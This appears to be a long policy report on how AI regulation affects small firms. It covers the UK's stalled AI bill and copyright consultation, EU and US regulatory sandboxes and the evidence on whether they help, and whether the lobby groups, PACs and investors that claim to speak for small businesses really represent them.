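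### The bill that never came

The UK Government reported that the consultation on its white paper drew 409 responses, some from small firms. Ministers kept their approach in their formal February 2024 reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. By then they had set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Like California's SB 53, such a law would have applied to almost no small firms, so the burden argument offered little reason to oppose it. The government nevertheless repeatedly postponed its bill and had not introduced one by December 2026.

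The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, focused on computing power, data and wider use of AI. It also recommended making the rules on using copyrighted works as training data at least as competitive as the EU's. Ministers have since proposed an AI Growth Lab, a regulatory sandbox, as another way to help firms without passing a general AI law.

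By the autumn of 2026 the government was talking about legislation again. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the only legislation under way was a wider cyber security bill covering essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On the same day as the speech, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how to identify and report near misses involving AI. Ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October to help the government understand AI cyber security incidents, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

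On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier models. He also opposed a legal duty to have independent experts test models before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own law, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach that agreement.

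Reynolds's objection concerns access to models, not the cost of compliance, and it applies to a bank as much as to a start-up. Still, a 12-person company whose only product runs on an American model could go out of business if it lost access, while a bank would lose a useful tool. But it is uncertain whether any developer would leave. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already has binding duties for these developers, but it is a much bigger market, so its experience can't show whether they would leave Britain.

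### Copyright, with small firms on both sides

Developers train AI models on huge numbers of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. Some AI start-ups want to use these works without negotiating licences, while small publishers, musicians and illustrators want payment and control over how their work is used. In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on four options, which its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out.

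| Option | What a developer may do | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| No change | whatever current law allows, which is disputed | owners, who have to detect and challenge copying |
| Stronger copyright | use a work only with a licence | developers, who have to get permission |
| Broad exception | copy works for data mining without permission | nobody |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's original preference) | copy works unless the owner has objected, and disclose more about training data | owners, who have to object |

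The government's preference for the opt-out caused a backlash in the creative industries, and the two Houses of Parliament fought over the issue while passing the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes the compromise, which required the government to publish an economic assessment and a wider report by 18 March 2026. Ministers had to count small firms' costs on both sides of the dispute because the Act required them to consider copyright owners, developers and users who are individuals or small or medium-sized businesses, as a briefing by the technology trade association CCIA, *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025), points out.

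An invented example shows why the count can't settle the dispute. Suppose a start-up with £2 million in revenue needs works from 500 publishers, and each negotiation takes £300 of staff and legal time. The start-up spends £150,000, or 7.5% of its revenue, before any licence fees. For a developer with £2 billion in revenue, the same £150,000 is 0.0075%. An opt-out saves the start-up that money, but an illustrator who earns £25,000 a year may then spend two working days, worth £400 or 1.6% of a year's income, marking pictures and checking websites. A publisher with £500 million in revenue could hire two people to do this work for £100,000, or 0.02% of its revenue.

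Either rule therefore costs small firms proportionately more than large ones, and the government's choice determines which small firms pay. The burden argument can't settle which of them should pay, because that depends on whether a creator has a right to refuse.

The dispute also matters less to some start-ups than to others. The UK Government notes that developers often train models in countries with the most flexible copyright laws. A British copyright exception would help a company that trains its own model in Britain, but would do very little for the hiring-software firm if it rents an American model.

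#### What the responses showed

The consultation received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the opt-out. Many people in the creative industries thought it would be impractical and undermine the value of their work. Some respondents in the AI and research sectors also disliked it because it would be stricter than the rules in other countries.

Most of the responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, including many individuals. Many repeated or built on template letters that campaigners had circulated. The total is therefore better evidence of how well creators organised than of how many small firms supported each side. A café that uses a chatbot to write its menu also had a small interest in the outcome, but probably didn't reply.

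In March 2026 the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option and did not choose another. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that doing so would help the economy and citizens, and admitted that its evidence was "limited and uncertain". Officials described the accompanying economic assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as "an illustration of the likely costs and benefits".

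For now, the existing law remains in force, and it also burdens small firms. An illustrator who suspects that a developer has copied their portfolio has to confirm it and then pay for a lawyer, and a start-up that trains a model in Britain can't be sure what it may use. Larger firms can cope more easily because they can litigate, negotiate licences or train abroad.

In a petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use in enough detail for creators to claim payment. The petition gathered 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of the number needed to be considered for a debate. In August 2026, the government replied with an offer to review best practice. A disclosure duty would help small creators, but small developers would have to keep the records, and the cost would depend on how much detail the law required.

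Government work on copyright was also running late. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Commons letter sent in October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage told Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, that it was unclear which minister and department were in charge of the issue. She also asked when the government would begin a consultation on AI copies of people's voices and faces, which had been due that summer, and how ministers were supporting collective licensing for smaller and independent creators.

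Collective licensing is the only idea in the dispute that could cut costs for small firms on both sides. One body sells licences on behalf of many creators, so the start-up in the example might sign one contract instead of 500, and the illustrator would not need a lawyer. The two sides would still disagree about the price, and some respondents to the consultation worried that large organisations would get better terms than individuals and small firms. In March the government decided not to intervene in the licensing market for the time being.

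## Do regulatory sandboxes help small firms?

Regulatory sandboxes probably help the small firms that get into them, mainly by showing them what the law requires. But most programmes take a few dozen firms at a time, and nearly all are open to large companies too.

### What happens in a sandbox

Suppose the 12-person company that sells hiring software joins a sandbox in its own EU country. The EU AI Act's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* sets out most of what follows:

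1. The company applies, and the national authority decides whether to admit it.
2. The two sides agree on a plan for what to test, for how long and with what safeguards. The plan can include a trial on real job applicants.
3. The company tests its product while officials explain the law's requirements and look for risks. They can suspend the test if the company can't reduce a serious risk.
4. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what it learned. If the company asks, the authority also certifies the work it completed successfully.

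The company can later use these documents to help show that its product complies, but they don't create a presumption of compliance. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *What the ‘AI Omnibus’ holds for businesses*, found this a little surprising, because complying with certain other EU rules does create such a presumption.

Authorities can't fine a company under the AI Act if it keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the officials' guidance in good faith. The company is also protected from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority in charge of that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance. However, it remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people.

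In an advisory sandbox, the rules still apply and the regulator helps the firm follow them. In a waiver sandbox, the government suspends a rule or promises not to enforce it. Advice reduces the cost of finding out what the law requires, while a waiver reduces the cost of complying, but only until it expires.

One EU sandbox rule, Article 59, comes close to a waiver. It lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing certain AI systems in the public interest. The hiring-software firm would be unlikely to qualify. It also has few high-risk duties that could be waived during the test, since most begin when the product goes on sale.

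### What happened to British financial firms

Regulatory sandboxes come from financial regulation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015 and admitted its first firms in November 2016. The FCA mostly gave advice, although it could relax its own rules in particular cases. Each firm got a case officer, who helped it design a test and apply for authorisation. The firm then tried its product on a limited number of customers for six months.

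Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, report that 375 firms applied for the first five rounds of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) sandbox and the FCA accepted 118. Firms of any size were eligible, and the FCA looked for genuine innovations that would benefit consumers. Most entrants were start-ups or small companies, but at least eight were large or listed firms, such as Lloyds and HSBC, or belonged to one.

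To measure the effect on funding, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. They followed 56 companies from 2014 to mid-2019, excluding large firms and those with incomplete data. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The gains were larger for smaller and younger firms, and lower where the chief executive already had a background in financial law. Both patterns fit the idea that entrants benefited from the regulator's advice.

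The 15% estimate is less exact than it looks because it depends on the unit used for the amounts raised. The firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. If a firm became 3.1 percentage points more likely to raise $1 million, this method would show a gain of about 43% with amounts in dollars and 2% with amounts in millions of dollars. The estimated rise in the chance of raising money doesn't depend on the unit.

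Selection is a problem for both estimates. The FCA picked promising firms and doesn't publish the names of those it rejected, so outsiders can't compare the two groups. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, but a company may apply when it is ready to launch and look for investors. It may also put off raising money until it has been accepted. The effect was strongest two to four quarters after entry and then shrank, which could reflect delayed fundraising as well as a real benefit. Cornelli and colleagues also found that 75% of entrants were still operating in 2022, compared with about 60% of similar firms outside, but the FCA may have chosen companies that were already more likely to survive.

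Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five rounds and found no significant gain after entry. They matched each entrant with a fast-growing start-up of the same age and industry. Entrants did better than the matched firms, but they had also done better before they joined. Entrants raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards, compared with 12.8% for the matched firms.

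The fundraising comparison covered only 38 entrants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree partly because they treat firms' characteristics differently. There is good evidence that the FCA admitted strong firms, but the evidence on whether the sandbox made them stronger is mixed.

An AI company might gain less from a sandbox than a financial firm would. A financial firm needs authorisation before it can trade, so investors have reason to value a regulator's help in getting it. The hiring-software firm needs no licence and can assess its own product.

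### Europe's AI sandboxes

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) invited applications in December 2024, aiming to help SMEs and start-ups in particular. Organisations of any size could apply (ESMARTCITY, 2025), but the sandbox had room for at most 12 high-risk systems (the law firm ECIJA, 2024). Participants got training and advice but no money. Spain had ruled out financial help, despite calls for it from a technology lobby group (Sifted, *Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox*, 2023).

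Spain's sandbox pilot drew 44 applications, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), published by the country's Ministry for Digital Transformation. Eleven systems had finished when the pilot closed in June 2026, after 14 months. One selected product uses genetic and clinical data to estimate a patient's risk of diseases such as diabetes.

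The number of small firms that took part is less clear. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) initially expected up to 18 SMEs and six start-ups to participate, but its closing statement gives the same figures for applicants. The figures more plausibly describe participants, since several firms can work on one system, but 24 is a maximum. Spain had no high-risk rules to waive for these firms, because the rules had not yet taken effect.

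Few other countries had got as far as Spain. In August 2025, 16 member states had not announced any plans for a sandbox, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). The 2026 amendments gave every country an extra year, until August 2027, to open one. A small firm in a country that opens its sandbox at the deadline may therefore have only four months to use it before the rules for hiring software start in December 2027, less than a third of the time Spain's pilot took.

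Under the Commission's draft rules, SMEs would take part in sandboxes free of charge, while authorities could recover their costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The AI Act also gives SMEs priority access, which matters a lot if a sandbox has only 12 places. But free entry doesn't cover the staff time that a long test takes, which is harder for a company of 12 people to spare than for a bank.

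Very few small firms will be able to use the planned EU-level sandbox, even though they have priority there, because it covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. Mistral could be eligible because it builds on its own models, but the hiring-software firm would not be if it rents an American model. Under the European Union's 2025 proposal, the AI Office would have opened this sandbox from 2028, but the final text only allows it to set one up. ACT, the app developers' association, called access "a promise, not yet a guarantee", because the entry requirements were still unclear.

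Article 60 of the AI Act may reach more small companies than sandboxes do. It lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, under a testing plan and with safeguards, and it has no fixed number of places. It originally covered the Act's list of high-risk uses, and in 2026 the European Union extended it to also cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Firms that use it don't get the advice or protection from fines that a sandbox offers.

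### Programmes that waive rules

American programmes and proposals go further than the EU's, as does a British plan.

| Programme | Who may enter | What it can lift |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Learning Laboratory, under a 2024 law | companies of any size that can show technical ability and enough money | part of the penalties, for 12 months, renewable once |
| Texas's sandbox, under the 2025 AI law | companies of any size | some state rules and licences, for up to 36 months |
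| UK AI Growth Lab, proposed in 2025 | companies testing AI in chosen sectors, such as health care and transport | selected regulations, temporarily |
| SANDBOX Act, proposed by US Senator Ted Cruz in 2025 | companies of any size | federal regulations, for two years at a time and up to ten in total |

Utah negotiates with one company at a time. An agreement can reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation before the state penalises it. The first agreement went to ElizaChat, a start-up developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. A company like that may not launch without relief from the risk of a penalty. The financial test is a reasonable way to protect users, but it also excludes some of the firms that can least afford to comply.

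In Texas, the attorney general can't prosecute a sandbox participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived, although the AI law's own bans still apply. The AI law imposes so few duties on private companies that a small developer will rarely need relief from it. The sandbox is more useful to a firm restricted by older rules, such as professional licensing.

Cruz's bill would let companies ask the White House's science office to have federal rules waived or modified. It would not change state laws, which were the main complaint of the founders who spoke in New York. Applicants would have to identify the rule that stands in their way and explain the risks of lifting it, which large companies already have lawyers to do.

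The AI Growth Lab would face the same difficulty unless ministers reserve places for small firms or help them apply. A waiver also gives its holder an advantage over rivals without one. If a large company gets a waiver and a start-up in the same market does not, the sandbox widens the gap between large and small firms that proponents of the burden argument complain about.

### A dozen places and 7,000 firms

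Commission staff expected about 7,000 more SMEs to qualify for the simpler quality management system. If all 27 member states ran annual sandboxes as big as Spain's, they would have room for 324 systems a year. Admitting one system from each of those 7,000 firms would take nearly 22 years, even if no large company took a place.

Governments could run bigger sandbox programmes, but each test needs officials who understand both the law and the product. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that administrative work and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits. Countries with better-funded authorities may also offer better sandboxes, and companies may choose the least strict sandbox.

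The defenders' best reply is that most of the benefit goes to firms outside the sandbox, because officials learn from a few participants and publish guidance that thousands can use. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency issued guidelines on the high-risk requirements, based partly on the pilot. Small firms had asked the Commission for similar guidance.

Hellmann and colleagues offer some support for this reply. When a firm entered the British sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of the firms outside the sandbox raised money after a year. They suggest that newcomers could copy solutions the regulator had already accepted, such as online quizzes that let investors certify their own knowledge. But the link was statistically significant in only a few of the quarters they tested, and a booming industry might attract both sandbox applicants and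 other start-ups.

The saving for each firm is likely to be small, though. If Spain's guidelines saved each of the 7,000 SMEs two working days, valued at the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues used, the total would be about €3.6 million, an excellent return on 11 tests. But each firm would save only about €500, while the 12-person provider faces a first-year bill of €160,000 or more.

Sandboxes could do more for firms outside them if governments used the results to change the rules. In December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, including guidance on collecting and analysing results (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify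 regulation from the bottom up.

The EU AI Act limits how much other firms can learn from a sandbox. National authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, which should include lessons and good practice. The exit reports contain the details a competitor could copy, but they become public only if both the authority and the company agree. A start-up has little reason to show its rivals how it got a difficult product through.

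## Who speaks for small firms?

Small firms seldom speak for themselves in debates about AI rules. Trade associations, political funds and investors usually speak for them, and several of these groups take money from large companies. A group with a large sponsor may still hold views that small firms share, or it may be a proxy that speaks in their name but mainly serves its sponsors.

### Why large companies pay for small firms' lobbying

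The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups of people with small stakes organise poorly. Suppose a rule costs 7,000 small software companies €10,000 a year each, and a €1 million campaign would get rid of it. Together the companies would save €70 million a year. But each company would get its saving whether or not it paid its €143 share of the campaign, so most would not pay. A large company that would save €5 million from the same change could pay for the whole campaign and still be €4 million better off.

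Olson also argued that when members are unequal in size, the largest tends to pay more than its share. By that reasoning, a small-business association is likely to have a very large company among its funders, even if the association is honest. But that company has no reason to pay for campaigns against itself, so small firms are less likely to find a sponsor for complaints about its fees or contract terms.

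Another economist, Bruce Yandle, looked at laws banning Sunday alcohol sales in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because closed shops sent them customers. The Baptists supplied the argument that politicians could repeat in public. In debates about AI rules, a founder who dreads the paperwork can fill the Baptists' role and a technology giant the bootleggers'. The founder may be sincere, and the two may never have met. The same pattern could describe Mistral's campaign against the EU's rules on foundation models.

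Sincerity is therefore a poor guide to whether a group is a proxy. Four questions help more:

- Who funds the group?
- Does it ever oppose its large funders?
- Would the relief it asks for go only to small firms?
- Do small firms agree with it when somebody independent asks them?

By Olson's reasoning, who funds a group is only a reason to look at it more closely. Whether the group opposes its funders is more revealing, but only on issues where small and large firms want different things.

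### The groups in Brussels

Most of the funding information below comes from *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies. ACT's budget figure comes from *Uncovering Big Tech’s hidden network* by Silva, Vranken and Bank. Some of the replies appear in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (Lomas, 2022).

| Group | Large companies behind it | The group's reply |
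|---|---|---|
| ACT, for app developers | Apple, which pays about half of a $13.5 million budget, and Amazon | sponsors have no "input or authority" over its positions |
| Allied for Startups | Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others | more than 40 start-up associations vote on its priorities every year |
| Coalition for Digital Ads of SMEs | SME Connect set it up, and SME Connect's "Friends of SMEs" include Amazon, Google and Meta | 14 organisations founded it, and it has always been open about belonging to SME Connect |
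| Connected Commerce Council (3C) | Google, and in the United States also Amazon | it discloses its partnership with Google and helps small firms engage with policymakers |

The Digital Markets Act was the best test of whether these groups would oppose their funders. This 2022 EU law limits how the largest platforms can treat the businesses that depend on them, and small app developers were among the firms it was meant to help. ACT, like Apple, warned that allowing other app stores on phones could damage consumers' trust and cause security problems. Also in 2022, ACT intervened on Apple's side in a Paris court case. The court fined Apple €1 million for imposing abusive terms on French app developers, the kind of firm ACT claims to represent.

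Some small developers may prefer Apple's controls, because customers who trust a store spend more in it. But four former ACT employees told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant role in the group's policy. ACT calls the article "highly questionable" and alleges that someone paid a former employee to make false accusations. Two campaign groups asked officials in 2023 to remove ACT from the EU's lobbying register, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group*.

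3C's record in Brussels is weaker still. It sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations that listed small firms as signatories. When journalists contacted these firms, most did not remember signing. SOMO reports that a lobbying firm ran 3C and that Google paid for its work in the EU.

In October 2022 three MEPs filed complaints with the register against Google, Amazon, Meta and several lobby groups, including Allied for Startups, SME Connect and 3C. They alleged that the groups had "pretended to be the official representatives of SMEs", as Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* reported. Google and Amazon denied breaking the rules. Allied for Startups said it fully complied with them, and 3C said the register had closed an earlier inquiry that June, satisfied with its entry. Compliance is a limited defence, because associations could lobby EU institutions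 without disclosing their funding, as the campaigners who complained about ACT pointed out. An MEP might therefore learn very little from an accurate entry about who was paying.

The critics have made mistakes too. Silva and colleagues originally wrote that most participants with links to the big platforms hid those links at public workshops on the Digital Markets Act. They later corrected this, because the Commission had given them incomplete records and many participants had disclosed their links.

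Allied for Startups is harder to judge than 3C. Its members are regional and national associations, according to LobbyFacts' *Allied for Startups asbl (AFS)*, so it has a real membership, but founders belong only indirectly. It told SOMO that its reliance on Big Tech money reflected a "deep interdependence" between American funding and the growth of start-ups. Allied for Startups (2026) also rejected a newer accusation that it tried to block digital consumer protections, saying it fully supported consumer protection because start-ups depend on their users' trust.

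### What a group without Big Tech money asked for

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms and takes no money from Big Tech. It lobbied on the AI Act at the same time as ACT and Allied for Startups, so readers can compare the three groups' demands.

| Issue | DIGITAL SME Alliance | Groups with Big Tech funding |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | August 2027 at the earliest, and at least six months after standards, sandboxes and guidance are ready | ACT: not before standards and guidance are ready |
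| Guidance for small firms | yes, along with mandatory sandboxes and fines adapted to a firm's size | ACT: yes |
| Developers of general-purpose models | binding duties and outside assessment for dominant developers, light rules for start-ups | Allied for Startups: no specific duties for any developer |
| Large companies' power in AI markets | public buyers should prefer European suppliers | ACT: further intervention is unnecessary |

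The groups agreed about the delay. In its joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance argued that only 15 of 45 planned technical standards had come out and only eight of 27 member states had appointed market surveillance authorities. It wrote that large companies could absorb the uncertainty, while small ones would have to guess. ACT made nearly the same request in *Ensuring the adoption of the AI and Digital Omnibus deliver real simplification* (2026). SMEunited also praised the delay, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025).

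None of them asked for a delay that would apply only to small firms. If that made a group a proxy, DIGITAL SME would be one too. The missing standards were a problem for firms of all sizes, so asking for a general delay doesn't show whether a group represents small businesses or is a front for Google.

The interests of small and large firms conflict over the demands on general-purpose models. *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* explains the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's position. A small company that rents a large model can't see the data that went into it or check how the supplier manages risk. If the supplier has no duties, the small company has to take its word for both, though it must still meet the high-risk rules itself.

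Allied for Startups took the opposite view in its *Industry Statement on the Risks of GPAI Regulation for Startups*. It argued that a general-purpose model has no specific purpose, so rules for it would blur the Act's approach of regulating uses according to their risk. It also argued that the rules would overlap with copyright law. It added that 45% of start-ups in a December 2022 survey considered their own AI system general-purpose and would have to comply.

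The 45% figure is much less alarming under the final Act, which puts these duties on whoever develops the model. A start-up that sells a product built on a rented model may well call the product general-purpose, but it usually doesn't have the developer's duties. Allied for Startups could have asked for an exemption limited to start-ups, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance did in December 2023. The alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* proposed defining the largest models by their computing power, number of end users and number of business users. Allied for Startups' position would have freed its own funders from the duties.

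The groups' different memberships may also help explain the split. Allied for Startups speaks for founders, some of whom want to build models. DIGITAL SME's members include companies that compete with American suppliers, and the European preference it wants in public procurement would bring them business. DIGITAL SME's independence from Big Tech doesn't make its figures reliable. It warned that up to 58% of AI systems could count as high-risk, more than twice the share that the appliedAI researchers later found among German start-ups.

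Associations that represent large companies also used the small-firm argument. In a November 2023 statement on foundation models, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), whose members include technology giants, warned that an SME with 50 employees could face costs of "well over €300,000" for one product. That is the disputed 2021 figure for providers of high-risk systems, not the cost of using a foundation model.

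ITIF, the think tank behind the estimate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion, takes money from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It told SOMO that judging its analysis by its funding was "intellectually insulting nonsense". ITIF has a point, since its funding doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the estimate's assumptions are a problem.

### The groups in the United States

3C's clearest American case concerns privacy, not AI. In 2025 California legislators considered AB 566, a bill that would require browsers to offer a setting to stop websites sharing personal data. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, took no public position but emailed small-business owners urging them to sign a 3C petition against the bill, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025). The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, learned of the emails from a reporter.

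Navah Hopkins, a business owner in Rhode Island who received one of the emails, called it "intentionally misleading". Bianca Blomquist of Small Business Majority, a nonprofit that represents 85,000 small firms, had received a similar email from Google the year before because she was on the mailing list of its free training programme. The method resembles the one Olson described. Small firms joined for the training, which gave the sponsor a list of people to mobilise.

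In 2022, 3C claimed 15,000 small-business members and published a directory of 5,000. It later took the directory down, after many of the firms told Politico that they weren't members. 3C has also defended its sponsors against competition law. In a letter to a House antitrust subcommittee, Ward (2020), then 3C's president, warned against letting small businesses become "collateral damage" in a battle between Congress and Big Tech.

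Asked about AB 566, 3C said that small-business owners were deeply concerned about their ability to advertise and find customers. It presented two owners at a press conference. One, Michelle Mak, who sells baby products, worried that customers who wanted fewer emails might also lose their discounts. Her concern is real, but it may have reached legislators only because it suits Google. On this evidence, 3C is closer to being a proxy than any of the other groups.

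#### The American Innovators Network

At its launch in 2025, the American Innovators Network named two investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and three venture-backed companies as its partners. Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake that year, joined them. In April 2026, the network reported that it had more than doubled in size (American Innovators Network, 2026).

American Innovators Network's partners include no technology giant, though Meta has a stake in one of them, Scale AI. In *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress*, the group says it wants "Big Tech kept in check". Yet the giants often support its proposals on AI law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names the group, along with Meta, Microsoft and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, as a supporter of Senator Cruz's plan to let companies of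 any size temporarily escape federal rules.

The American Innovators Network seldom limits its requests to small firms. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, it promised to mobilise supporters in all 50 states for the moratorium, which would have covered every company. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the group also campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, while saying that it supported "thoughtful regulation" of genuinely high-risk uses. When Governor Hochul signed the act, the group thanked her in *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that recognised Little Tech's needs, but still objected to a growing patchwork of state laws. The amendments helped well-funded laboratories with low sales, though the cut in penalties mostly helped larger companies.

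#### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It is funded by donors and has no members. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Gage says the network believes, among other things, that regulation entrenches incumbents.

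Leading the Future's organisers say they want "sensible guardrails" and not deregulation, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. But one of its main targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who sponsored the RAISE Act. The act's heaviest duties don't apply to any small firm. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from campaign finance records that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores in the Democratic primary.

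Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman had already told OpenAI's staff that he would not make a second $25 million donation, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

### What small firms say in surveys

The surveys that lobby groups quote mostly come from people with a stake in the answer. The best-known American one is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business Report 2025* (2025), produced with Teneo Research. It covered 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). CIO Dive reports that 65% worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points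 in a year.

The sample is large, and the firms' worry is probably genuine. But the question combines three kinds of law, and a firm can worry about the cost of a law without wanting Congress to abolish the protection it provides. The Chamber also represents larger companies and has its own position on state laws.

Two polls about online advertising show how much a survey's results can depend on who pays for it. Google and 3C commissioned a survey of 1,200 small and medium-sized American firms, and 82% attributed the previous year's revenue growth directly to personalised ads (AdExchanger, *Ad tech leans on SMBs*). Amnesty International and Global Witness, which campaign against ads that track people online, commissioned YouGov to poll 617 leaders of French and German SMEs. Three out of four thought such ads undermined privacy and other human rights, and more than two thirds felt they had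 no choice but to advertise with Google and Facebook (Amnesty International, *Don't let Big Tech fool you*, 2022).

Both results can be right, because a shop owner may depend on Google's ads and resent it. Each sponsor asked about the part of that experience that helped its case.

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) has since surveyed small firms about AI. In its *New study reveals small business enthusiasm for AI*, 62% of respondents were excited about AI's potential to help their business grow. This is evidence that they like the tools, but it doesn't show that they oppose rules for the companies that make them.

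The closest thing to a neutral survey is the European Commission's own, in which small and medium-sized firms complained most about unclear rules, but its 106 respondents chose to take part. Nobody seems to have run a more useful survey, which would ask, for example, a garden centre with 15 employees that buys hiring software whether it would rather pay €225 more a year for a tool the supplier has tested for bias, or save the money and carry the risk itself.

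### Investors in firms that are small for now

Venture capital firms fit neither description well. They own part of the small firms they speak for, so they are not really outsiders invoking those firms' interests. But they expect almost all of their profit to come from the few that grow large.

Suppose a fund buys 20% of each of 20 start-ups. Nineteen return very little, and one reaches a value of €1 billion. A size exemption that saves each start-up €90,000 a year for three years is worth about €1.1 million to the fund. A rule that permanently lowers the value of the successful company by 2% costs the fund €4 million. The fund therefore has more reason to care about the rules for large companies than about an exemption for small ones, even if it has never taken money from Google.

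This probably explains much of what the American Innovators Network asks for. It also explains why investors disagree with Big Tech on only some subjects. Y Combinator held a conference on competition in Washington in April 2025, and its head, Garry Tan, told a Senate committee that Apple's "monopolistic control" kept the newest AI from its customers, according to Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*. This is real opposition to Big Tech, and 3C has no comparable record.

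Andreessen Horowitz complains in its programme for Little Tech that regulators stop start-ups from selling themselves to big companies. David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, argues that this amounts to defending Big Tech's right to take over Little Tech so that investors can cash out. Founders might want this too, because many of them make their money by selling to Google. But the sale doesn't help the small firms that have to compete with Google afterwards.

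Charles Hudson, who runs the venture firm Precursor Ventures, says large investors have stepped in because small start-ups lack the resources for politics and the giants no longer share their concerns. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, complained on a Lawfare podcast that assessing harmful uses far downstream takes a larger team than a start-up has. Many small firms that no investor has ever funded also lack such a team, but their interests differ from the start-ups' when a rule protects them as customers.

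### Do large developers want the rules?

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies make the opposite charge, that the largest AI developers support regulation because small rivals can't afford to comply. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms, calling people worried about AI the Baptists and the heads of AI companies the bootleggers. The firm's policy team refers to a "regulatory capture game" in *Catching up on the current moment*.

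A large firm could plausibly profit from regulation that burdens its smaller rivals. Suppose a licence costs every developer €10 million a year, and the small rivals that can't afford it have €400 million in combined sales. A large developer that wins half of those sales and keeps 30% as profit gains €60 million, six times the cost of its own licence. The GDPR had a similar effect for a while, when websites dropped small advertising vendors and Google's share rose, but this doesn't show that Google had wanted the law.

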